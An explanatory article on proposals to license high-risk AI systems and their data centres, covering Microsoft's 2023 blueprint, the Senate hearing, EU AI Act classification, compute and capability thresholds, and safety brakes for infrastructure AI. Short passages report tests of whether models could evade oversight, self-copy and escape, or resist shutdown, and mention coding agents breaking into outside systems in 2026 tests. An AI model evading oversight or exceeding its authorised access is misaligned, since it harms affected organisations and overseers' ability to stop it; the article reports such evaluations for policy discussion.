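# Licensing high-risk AI systems and the infrastructure they run on

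## What an AI licence is and where the proposal came from

An AI licence is permission that a person or company must get from a public authority before building, releasing or running a certain kind of artificial intelligence system. The authority attaches conditions and can suspend or withdraw the licence. Governments already license doctors, banks and nuclear power stations in a similar way, and since 2023 some companies, legislators and researchers have argued that the most dangerous AI systems should need a licence too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the fullest version of the idea in *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint that the company issued on 25 May 2023.

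### What makes something a licence

A driving licence has all the parts. It requires prior permission, because the state must test and approve people before they may drive alone on a public road. Its conditions limit which vehicles the holder may drive and may require them to wear glasses. Police officers can inspect by stopping drivers to check, and a court can take the licence away. A licence without any one of these parts would be much weaker. For example, if nobody could withdraw a driving licence, it would give its holder little reason to drive well after passing the test.

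Senator Lindsey Graham made much the same point about AI at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, using nuclear power as his example. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records him saying that people cannot simply build a nuclear power plant, because a commission has to license it and governs how they build it. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI licences, because he thought a company that could lose its business had an incentive to do things right. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed with him.

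A licence also shifts the burden of proof. Ordinarily a company may sell a product until someone shows that it breaks the law. Under licensing, the company must first show that the product complies. A year before the hearing, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) argued for this reversal in *From Transparency to Justification*. They wanted the law to presume that high-risk models are unlawful until their developers show them to be fair, accurate and free of discrimination. ("High-risk" here means that a law or proposal sets stricter duties for a system because of what it can do, how independently it acts or what harm it could cause.) Malgieri and Pasquale conceded that such a standard might not look workable yet, and suggested starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms. In a later article, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they explicitly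 called the idea licensing.

People often confuse licences with registration and certification. Registration puts a name on a list. A car owner registers the car so that the state can trace it, but registration doesn't check whether the owner can drive. Microsoft wants a register for AI alongside licences, so that the public can look up where high-risk systems are in use. In certification, an outside body states that a product meets a published standard, as a testing laboratory does when it puts its mark on a kettle. Some shops may refuse to stock a kettle without the mark, but the manufacturer can sell it elsewhere unless a law forbids it. Smith, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), suggested that European public bodies could demand certificates from suppliers of high-risk AI. A supplier without one would lose government contracts but could still sell to everyone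 else.

An audit examines what a company has done while already trading, as when an accountant goes through the year's books and reports any errors. A transparency duty requires a company to disclose information. A cereal maker, for example, has to print the sugar content on the box, but the duty doesn't limit how much sugar it can use. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, asked about "nutrition labels" for AI, and Altman thought they were a great idea. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, was also in favour but saw a technical difficulty. If the data used to train a model already contained the answers to a test, a good score shows little about how the model handles anything new, so a trustworthy label depends on knowing what the data were. Liability allows a person who suffers harm to sue. In Graham's example, someone who falls because a ladder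 breaks can sue its maker, but receives compensation only after the fall.

A licensing scheme can include all of these. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman asked for an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability, safety tests that a model must pass before release (one would check whether it can copy itself and escape), and independent audits. An audit or a register can therefore appear in a bill whether or not it requires a licence. A law requires a licence if a company that never applies commits an offence by operating. If the company may keep operating and only owes a fine for a missing form, the law has created some other duty.

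Licensing also takes more work to set up than the alternatives. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists what a government would need: a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria, and standards for evaluating products before they reach the market. Setting these up would take months, if not years. But Stanford HAI adds that many of its concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. The full study, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), examines the technical and institutional feasibility of all four tools. A government that chose a milder tool would still have difficulty finding people who can evaluate an AI model.

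### Where a licence could apply

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers work through enormous quantities of data, which for a language model means billions of pages of text, and adjust these numbers to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone types a question into ChatGPT. Training and inference both take compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. At this scale, compute requires specialised chips in very large buildings.

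Training and inference can happen in different places. Microsoft built a single supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's training work, with more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once. It ranked among the five most powerful in the world when it opened in 2020. Running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, also took data centres full of advanced chips, but these were in several countries and did not need the same highly specialised equipment. The weights are only data, and Smith calls it "currently trivial" to move them across a border. An authority that controls only training therefore has little influence over where a model runs afterwards or what people use it for.

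Suppose that a city's water utility buys software to decide when to open its valves. The software sends readings from the pumps to a general-purpose model, and the model runs in a cloud company's data centre. A licence could apply at any of three layers here:

- At the application layer, the utility would need permission to let this program control the valves.
- At the model layer, the developer would need permission to train or release the model, whatever anyone later does with it.
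- At the data-centre layer, the cloud company would need permission to run such systems on its machines.

Smith divides regulation along the same lines. He thinks existing law will mostly be enough for applications. For example, a bank that is barred from discriminating by race when it grants mortgages is also barred from doing so with AI. His proposed new licences would apply to the two lower layers.

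Other companies doubted that regulation should target the model. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators to write rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the makers of these tools should need a licence, she would say only "some of them, potentially, yes", and she did not want a new agency. Google similarly wanted existing regulators to extend their rules to AI, each in its own sector, according to *Microsoft*, a Fortune news report from that month (Kahn, 2023).

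The disagreement is about whether anyone can judge a general-purpose model before knowing its use. If the danger lies in the use, such as controlling a valve, it makes sense to license the system that controls the valve. That does not help if a model is dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its maker intended, or if its makers do not know what it can do. Smith emphasises the second worry. He writes that developers had seen abilities emerge in larger models that they had not predicted and could not observe in smaller ones, and that despite rigorous testing they had sometimes learned a model's outer limits only by releasing it to users in a controlled way. This is a fair reason to examine models before release, but it also poses a slight problem for a licensing authority, which would have to base its decision on the same tests.

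### The Senate hearing and Microsoft's blueprint

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT. In his opening statement he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, endorsed the call nine days later. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that day that an agency should hear about a powerful model's test results before the model goes into use, and that "AI will require a license".

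The blueprint contains two separate proposals, though, and only one of them answers Altman. The other is about AI that controls critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would gravely harm the public, such as power, water, transport and emergency services. For these Smith sets out four steps:

1. The government defines the class of high-risk AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Smith's suggested criteria look at how independently a system acts, whether it has physical effects and how much harm it could do.
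2. Developers build a safety brake into each of these systems, that is, a means of detecting unintended behaviour and of disengaging or deactivating the system.
3. Operators test and monitor the systems, in the setting where they will actually work, to make certain that people stay in control.
4. Operators run the systems only on licensed infrastructure: data centres or other computing facilities whose owner holds a licence and can step in if the first brake fails.

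The blueprint is slightly inconsistent about who is responsible for the second step. Its detailed text puts the duty to build the brake on developers, while the foreword puts it on operators. The difference would matter a great deal to a water utility that buys its software from someone else. Only the fourth step involves a licence. The utility would have to meet the duties in the second and third steps, but whoever runs the computers applies for the licence, which could be the utility itself if it built its own facility.

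The model licence, by contrast, would apply to a small number of highly capable frontier models. A developer would need one even if the model was never used to control equipment such as a pump. Smith wanted a new regulator to grant these licences, and to license data centres too so that it could enforce the requirement.

The proposals differ in which systems they cover. A modest program that switches circuits on a regional power grid could fall under the infrastructure rule without needing a model licence. A frontier chatbot that helps students with essays would need a model licence but would not fall under the infrastructure rule. Both would apply only if somebody connected the frontier model to the grid.

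The two proposals are still easy to confuse, partly because both extend to data centres. Microsoft combined them in its own chart of the regulatory layers, which lists human control over systems that manage critical infrastructure among the conditions for training and running powerful models. A month later, Smith again listed safety brakes and the licensing of highly capable models separately. Campaigners have since merged the two deliberately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the youth group Encode Justice, calls for a single tiered regime covering both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, much like the framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed.

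There may be good administrative reasons for a single regime, but arguments about one proposal do not transfer to the other. Engineers' long experience of fitting brakes to lifts and trains lends some support to the infrastructure rule, but does very little to show that an official can tell in advance whether a general-purpose model is safe to release. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft's scheme would require developers to check who their customers are, which those who let anyone download their models could hardly do. That is a serious problem for a model licence and a much smaller one for a rule about who may run a city's water supply.

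Altman, the proposal's best-known sponsor, has since moved away from it, so supporters of licensing can no longer argue that the industry is asking for it. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Smith, a fellow witness, also urged a hands-off approach. By September 2026 Altman was calling the US government's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but that review was voluntary. The Hoover Institution notes that the June 2026 executive order on sharing frontier models with federal evaluators expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

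Microsoft left most of the hard parts open, and Smith described his suggestions as "early ideas". A legislature adopting either proposal would have to settle which systems it covers, where they may run, and what engineers must build into them so that a person can stop them. It would also have to choose whether a new agency makes the decisions, as Altman and Smith wanted in 2023, or existing regulators do, as IBM and Google preferred. Someone would also have to judge whether the gain in safety outweighs the drawbacks, including the harm to competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance when it published the blueprint, and GeekWire observed at the time that few other companies could match those resources in getting through a licensing programme.

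## Which AI systems count as high-risk

Companies need to know which AI systems require a licence. A law can define these systems by their use, by the amount of computation used to train the model, or by what the model can do in tests. Microsoft's blueprint applies the first criterion to AI that controls infrastructure. It applies the other two to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Each criterion includes some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones, but which systems these are depends on the criterion.

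### Microsoft's four criteria

In the United States the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies critical infrastructure, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, recognises 16 sectors of it, including energy, communications and emergency services. Plenty of the AI in those sectors is harmless. Smith gives office productivity tools and customer service agents as examples. To pick out the systems that need a safety brake, he offers four criteria as "one place to start". The government might focus on systems that:

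- make choices or act in ways that affect a large network, such as a power grid;
- handle physical inputs and outputs, such as pressure readings and the opening of valves;
- run wholly or partly without human direction; and
- carry a serious risk of harm on a large scale, whether to people and property, the economy or the environment.

The blueprint doesn't specify whether a system must meet all four criteria. The "and" before the last one suggests it must. But Smith offers the list only to start a discussion, and just before it he names highly capable systems, increasingly autonomous systems and systems that cross the digital-physical divide as if these were separate groups. The table applies both readings to five systems.

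| System | Large network | Physical inputs or outputs | Autonomous | Large-scale harm | If all four must hold | If one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch controller, which tells power stations how much to generate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High-risk | High-risk |
| A utility's customer chatbot, which answers questions about bills | No | No | Yes | No | Not high-risk | High-risk |
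| Traffic-signal optimiser, which retimes the lights across a city | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Depends on the harm | High-risk |
| Automated trading system, which buys and sells shares | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, economic | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| General coding agent with network access, which writes and runs programs | Depends on its access | Only if someone connects it to equipment | Yes | Arguable | Not high-risk until someone connects it | High-risk |

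Smith can't have meant that meeting one criterion is enough to make a system high-risk, because a customer service chatbot would then count as high-risk, and he names customer service agents as low-risk. A spam filter would also qualify, because it sorts email without human supervision.

The strict reading, which requires all four criteria to hold, also has a problem. It excludes the trading system, even though the fourth criterion expressly mentions economic harm. On 6 May 2010 an automated program selling futures contracts helped set off a crash in which US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes before recovering. Under the strict reading, this sort of harm counts only when the system also deals with something physical, such as a pump or a power line. Smith may have wanted that, since his examples are grids, water systems and city traffic, but then it is odd that he lists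 economic harm without stating this restriction.

His proposal also requires, before the four criteria apply, that a system control critical infrastructure. This condition does more than the criteria to determine which systems count as high-risk. The chatbot fails it on either reading, and so does the coding agent, unless an engineer at a water company, for example, gives it access to the valves. The trading system is harder to classify because financial services are one of CISA's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Once a system meets the infrastructure condition, requiring only one of the four criteria adds almost nothing, since any program that controls a power grid already acts on a large network.

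It would make more sense to require the risk of large-scale harm in every case and to treat the other three criteria as signs of it. That would exclude the chatbot, let a regulator consider the trading system, and make the traffic-light case depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Many junctions have separate hardware that prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light together, so a faulty optimiser there would cause jams and delay ambulances but probably wouldn't cause crashes. Whether a jammed city counts as large-scale harm depends on thresholds that Smith does not give, such as how many people must suffer and for how long.

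### The European Union's list of uses

Article 6 of the European Union's AI Act defines high-risk AI systems, which are subject to legal duties but do not need a licence. A system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU safety law already requires an outside assessment. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

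The relevant use is the one the provider intends, judging by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how to apply this test. They do not bind the courts, but their dozens of worked examples make them much easier to test than Microsoft's four criteria.

The European Commission treats the list of high-risk uses in Annex III as exhaustive, so a use that merely resembles a listed one doesn't qualify, and only a formal amendment can add a new one. The list includes credit scoring of private individuals but not share trading. A small lender's scoring program therefore counts as high-risk, while a program that trades billions of euros a day does not. This fits the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, since a refused loan directly affects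 a person's life. Protection against a market crash has to come from financial regulation.

The infrastructure entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission interprets this to mean components that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, such as a fire alarm in a cloud data centre or a pressure sensor in a water main. This excludes software that only makes the service cheaper or more efficient, and software that only defends against hackers.

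McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) identifies a further condition, which is that a member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same valve software could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at its smaller neighbour. This rule is defensible if the neighbour serves one village, but less so if hundreds of small companies buy the same software and it fails at all of them on the same day.

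The Commission counts a traffic-signal optimiser as high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but not if it only analyses the same data and offers insights. This distinction is sensible, but Microsoft's criteria do not make it, since they cover systems that either "process or direct" physical inputs.

The grid dispatch controller is the easiest case under Microsoft's criteria, but it is hard to classify here. Its main job is to match generation to demand at the lowest cost, which looks like optimisation, but it also keeps the grid stable, which looks like protection. The Commission also asks whether a backup system would prevent the harm, and grids have separate relays that disconnect overloaded lines. A provider could therefore argue that its controller isn't a safety component, even though a failure might black out a region.

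The law itself is less favourable to that provider. In July 2026, two months after the draft guidelines appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The new definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still covers a component if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property, so the dispatch controller should count. But according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary from a European transport-technology body, the amended text also excludes systems that serve solely for user convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance, and lawyers will presumably dispute what "solely" means.

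Some of the Commission's examples are difficult to tell apart. It counts a system that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data as high-risk if the system supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. But it lists a system that detects anomalies in the same kind of data for a human operator to check as not high-risk. It also lists a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage as not high-risk, reasoning that a false warning would not cause an outage and that the grid has other safeguards. The first point does not address the more worrying error, a missed warning, which would leave the grid entirely dependent on those other safeguards.

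A use-based list can make two kinds of error, leaving out risky systems and including fairly harmless ones. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes could mislead the companies that buy and sell power, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt supply. It still does not classify the system as high-risk, because the link to the harm is not direct. Yet it classifies a translation tool that lets a transport control centre talk to drivers as high-risk, though most people would consider the tool fairly harmless.

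#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use from Annex III can still escape the label if it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) gives four grounds, and one is enough. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by the level of course;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a finished report;
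- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a school checks a teacher's marking for inconsistencies; or
- prepare material for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating the documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. A provider also can't qualify for it just by having a person approve the output. For example, a program that recommends which applicant to admit plays a decisive part even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission also looks at a chain of programs as a whole, including AI agents that act together, so a provider can't gain the exemption by splitting a high-risk system into parts that would each qualify alone.

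The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, under the supervision of national authorities. This reduces paperwork for the many harmless tools in these areas, but it leaves the initial decision to the party with the most to gain from an exemption. That matters little for infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald observes that a system which directly protects a pipeline or a bridge does more than the narrow, supportive work the exemption covers. The utility's chatbot needs no exemption, because answering questions about bills is not a safety function.

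#### General-purpose systems

A general coding agent has no single use, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on how its provider describes it. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose, and the agent will qualify as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service won't prevent this if the advertising shows the agent running a water plant. If a utility puts an agent that wasn't classified as high-risk to a high-risk use, the utility can become subject to the provider's obligations.

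This closes an obvious loophole, but the resulting label has little to do with how dangerous a system is. Two identical agents could get different labels because one company's lawyers worded its documents more carefully. A very capable assistant with modest documentation could avoid the high-risk label that a weak one gets for its boastful advertising. A legislature worried about the model itself needs some way to measure it.

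### Counting training operations

Training compute is the easiest thing to measure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepts that regulating by ability would be more direct. But he sees the same problem as Smith, that surprising abilities may come to light only after training or release, when someone may already have stolen the model or done harm with it. By contrast, a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins.

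Two enacted laws set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. "Systemic risk" is a category for models, separate from the high-risk label for systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. That total includes later fine-tuning.

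For a language model, engineers estimate the number with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take an illustrative model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

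6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model's training compute is a fifth above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. To reach the Californian threshold when trained on the same text, it would need more than 830 billion parameters. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so it is also between the two thresholds.

The developer of the illustrative model could also stop training after 16 trillion tokens. The total would then be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. EU law partly accounts for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

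#### Better algorithms

A bigger problem is that the same ability takes less computation over time. Smith calls compute an imperfect proxy and expects better algorithms to make it less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, about the size of the model above. A year later it would take 6.25 × 10^24, below both thresholds, though a model with that ability would be no less dangerous. Any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

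A legislature can update the threshold, but whether it should rise or fall depends on the law's aim. Belfield says that governments intend it to rise, so that it affects only a small number of models at the frontier. That makes sense if the aim is to examine the newest and least understood models. If the aim is to control a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that danger takes fewer resources to produce. A single threshold can't do both, and a law that raises it to spare smaller developers will exempt some models that were worth examining the year before.

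Belfield acknowledges that his proposals rely heavily on the assumptions that larger training runs will keep producing better models and that these runs will need huge, visible data centres. He thinks the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

#### Computation after training

Neither number includes the arithmetic a model does in use. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 for the illustrative model. If a user lets it work on a hard problem for a million tokens, trying different approaches and checking its results, it performs 2 × 10^17 operations. This is about one sixty-millionth of the training total, but it may determine whether the model solves the problem. A company can also run a thousand copies at once. With no change in its training total, a model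 that seemed ordinary enough to be safe when it answered in one sentence may be much more capable when its owner pays for more computation.

A compute threshold is therefore close to useless for the infrastructure rule. A dispatch controller for one region's grid might have 10 million parameters and learn from a billion sensor readings. If the same rule of thumb for training compute roughly holds, that makes 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold. The chatbot that explains the utility's bills may well run on a model above both thresholds, so a compute threshold would cover that model but miss the controller that runs the power stations.

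The threshold works better for frontier models, provided that crossing it leads to closer examination and not automatic refusal. Belfield points out that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so compliance would take up a small part of their budgets. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to do some testing. The opposite error is worse, because a dangerous model below the threshold might go unexamined.

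### Testing for dangerous abilities

Smith would begin with a compute threshold, because it is the best option available, and replace it "in short order" with one based on abilities that matter for safety and security. The second threshold would last longer, because a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a hospital's computers is dangerous whether its training took 10^26 operations or a tenth of that.

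The EU Act already works this way in principle. Its legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the number of operations only creates a presumption that it does. But the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, much as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI. A model can therefore drop out of the class because its competitors have improved, without losing any of its own abilities. A threshold based on danger has to specify which capabilities are dangerous, and someone then has to test for them.

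In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. According to Smith, it concluded that neither was capable enough to do so. Belfield expects government institutes to run similar tests before release, and also to check whether a model would help someone build cyber or biological weapons.

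A law would have to set a threshold on such tests, and whether a model crosses it depends heavily on how the test is run. Suppose a rule classifies a model as high-risk if it completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task. With one attempt per task, it completes about a fifth of them and falls well below the threshold. With ten independent attempts per task, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, which puts it far above. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a determined attacker will try more than once. The rule therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how much computation it may use.

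Failure in a test is also weaker evidence than success. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, while a failure shows only that this attempt, with these instructions, did not work. Somebody else may find better instructions a month after release. This is the main way a capability threshold misses dangerous models.

A test can also classify harmless models as high-risk. A virology quiz is cheap to run, but a high score may only mean that the model knows what is in the textbooks. If that were enough to make a model high-risk, a study aid for medical students would need a licence. A test that follows real laboratory work would distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones far better, but would cost far more. A secret test, such as the US government's classified benchmark for cyber abilities, is harder to train for, but a developer can't easily check in advance whether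 its model will count as high-risk.

Schuett and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the rules for frontier developers generally. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but take more work to apply. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and making them more specific over time, since regulators still have limited expertise. That may be good advice for developers' safety duties, but it is harder to follow when deciding who needs a licence, because a company that misjudges a vague boundary would be operating illegally. Smith's plan to start with a compute threshold has the advantage of a clear boundary, despite its faults.

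Capabilities can be tested only once a model is at least partly trained, so a capability threshold can't determine who may begin training. A legislature that wants to license training has to rely on compute or on a forecast of the model's capabilities. If it only wants to license release, it can use compute to select models for testing and use the results to decide which are high-risk. The compute threshold should then be fairly low, since an unnecessary test does much less harm than failing to test a dangerous model.

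This approach is more useful for the coding agent than for the other four systems. It is hard to tell from the agent's documentation how dangerous it is, and its training total is only a rough guide. The main concern is whether it can get into networks it isn't authorized to use, and agents of this general kind did break into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. Tests of this kind would miss the risk from the grid dispatch controller. A program that can only balance one region's grid would show no dangerous abilities, but a mistake in it could still black out the region.

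## Mechanisms that detect and stop unintended behaviour

A grid controller can pass all its tests and still go wrong in use, perhaps because a sensor fails or people use electricity in ways the training data didn't contain. Microsoft's blueprint calls for a safety brake for such faults. The brake can either disengage the system, which takes away its control of the equipment, or deactivate it, which stops the program itself.

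Smith compares these mechanisms to the brake that Elisha Otis invented for lifts. At the World's Fair in New York in 1854, Otis cut the cable that held his lift above a crowd, and the brake caught the car immediately. But a lift is an unusually easy case. Otis's brake had to detect only one failure, a broken cable. It worked without anyone making a decision, and a lift that has stopped is safe. An AI system that runs a city's water supply can fail in many ways, some of them hard to tell from normal operation, and stopping it may cause harm.

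### How a safety brake works

Suppose that a water utility lets an AI system control the pumps and valves that fill a storage tank. A full safety brake has six steps:

1. Engineers define normal behaviour. For example, the water level must stay between two and five metres, and no valve may move more than ten times an hour.
2. Sensors and logs monitor the system, recording the readings it receives, the commands it sends and what the water actually does.
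3. A separate program compares these records with the limits and raises an alarm if anything falls outside them.
4. Somebody decides whether to stop the system. This can be an operator in the control room, or the engineers can decide in advance by writing a rule.
5. A switch disengages the system, so that its commands no longer reach the valves.
6. A safe fallback takes over, such as the simpler control software that the utility used before, or an operator who works the valves by hand.

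Most of this is ordinary engineering. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends nearly all of it for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The US agency CISA wrote this voluntary guidance with other American bodies and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. It advises operators to set thresholds for safe behaviour, log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and decide in advance when to go back to a system without AI.

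Normal behaviour is hard to define. A system that kept the tank at 2.1 metres all day would be within the limits but would leave very little water for fighting a fire. CISA suggests that operators can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection as they gain experience, looking for statistically unusual behaviour even if it breaks no rule. It would probably catch the low tank, but it might also raise an alarm on the first day of a heatwave, when the system is correctly responding to unusual demand.

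Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even when the error rate is low. Suppose the monitor checks the system once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 1,000, or about 1.4 times a day. If a real fault occurs once every 100 days, operators will get about 144 false alarms for every real one and may well stop taking alarms seriously. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. The utility could wait for three bad readings in a row, which would prevent many false alarms but delay detection of a real fault by two minutes.

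Microsoft's blueprint was inconsistent about whether developers or operators should build the safety brake. Smith (2023) was clearer in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, which proposed that developers build the brake and that whoever deploys the system be required to prove they can operate it. This division is sensible because developers know the software, while deployers know the conditions on site, such as how long a utility's staff take to reach a valve at night.

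### The Pentagon's version

Smith's design principle uses almost the same words as one the US military adopted three years earlier. The last of the five principles in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* is that AI should be "governable". Both texts call for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

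Smith's version and the Pentagon's differ slightly in who has this ability. In Smith's, the system itself must be able to disengage or deactivate. The Pentagon's sentence is looser and could also describe a department that builds AI so that its staff can switch it off. Neither text states whether a person or a machine should decide to switch the system off.

The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the Pentagon's AI principles in 2019, first worded the one on unintended behaviour much like the final version. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some members thought this wording left too much to chance, so the board changed it to require "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The Pentagon dropped those words when it adopted the principles in February 2020. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*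 reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the changes to lawyers. There may be no deeper reason for the omission, but it removed the only part of the principle that addressed who or what shuts a system down.

Breaking Defense (2019) describes a more basic difficulty with the board's original wording. A system that diagnoses its own faults needs an awareness of itself and its surroundings that AI did not have at the time, and unintended consequences are by definition hard to predict. This is a serious problem for a mechanism meant to detect any unintended behaviour. It is a much smaller problem for the storage tank, because engineers can fit a sensor at five metres without predicting why the water might rise above that level.

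### When switching off is dangerous

A power grid has no safe stopped state, as a lift does, because supply has to match demand all the time. If a grid's dispatch controller stops at five in the afternoon, the power stations keep following their last instructions while people come home and turn on their ovens. Reserves can meet the extra demand for a while, but if nothing takes over from the controller, the grid company may have to cut off some customers to protect the rest.

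Hospitals face the same problem on a smaller scale. If an AI system adjusts the dose on a pump that delivers a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure, stopping the pump could be as dangerous as an overdose. A better mechanism would disconnect the AI system, keep the pump running at the last dose a doctor approved, and alert a nurse.

A working fallback therefore matters as much as the switch that turns the AI off. CISA recommends that AI systems "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations, and that operators' emergency plans include ways to bypass or replace them. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. If a utility automates its valves and the last staff who can work them by hand retire ten years later, the switch will still turn off the AI, but nobody will be able to take over. The only real remedy is to practise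 manual operation, which costs money and has no visible benefit in most years.

### How fast the brake has to be

A brake prevents harm only if all its steps finish in time:

detection time + decision time + disengagement time < time from the start of the fault until damage

Suppose a fault in the valve system will burst a pipe after 30 seconds. The monitor takes 2 seconds to detect the fault, an operator takes 45 seconds to understand the alarm and decide, and the switch takes 1 second to work. The table compares this with two other designs.

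| Design | Detect | Decide | Disengage | Total | Time until damage | Works in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator decides | 2 s | 45 s | 1 s | 48 s | 30 s | No |
| A rule decides automatically | 2 s | Almost 0 | 1 s | About 3 s | 30 s | Yes |
| An operator decides, and the valves can move only half as fast | 2 s | 45 s | 1 s | 48 s | 60 s | Yes, with 12 s to spare |

In the first design, the pipe bursts 18 seconds before the system disengages. A faster sensor would not prevent this, because even instant detection saves only 2 seconds. The operator would have to decide within 27 seconds. Someone who is alert and has seen the same fault before may manage that, but a city shouldn't rely on it, so this fault needs an automatic brake.

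The third design assumes that halving the speed of the valves doubles the time until damage. Real pipes may not follow this rule exactly, but engineers can often slow the valves, and doing so lets a person stay in charge. It also makes the water system slower to respond when demand changes suddenly.

An automatic brake acts on every false alarm, including those an operator could dismiss. At the false alarm rate above, it would disconnect the AI system more than once a day. That might be tolerable for a storage tank with good backup software, but it would be unacceptable for a hospital pump if each disconnection interrupted treatment.

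CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In a fault this fast, a person who only watches for alarms responds too late. The utility would have to either have operators approve each command before it reaches the valves, or let a rule stop the system and have operators review the decision afterwards. Smith wants people to remain in control "at all times". An automatic brake can meet that requirement only in the sense that people choose its rules beforehand and can override it.

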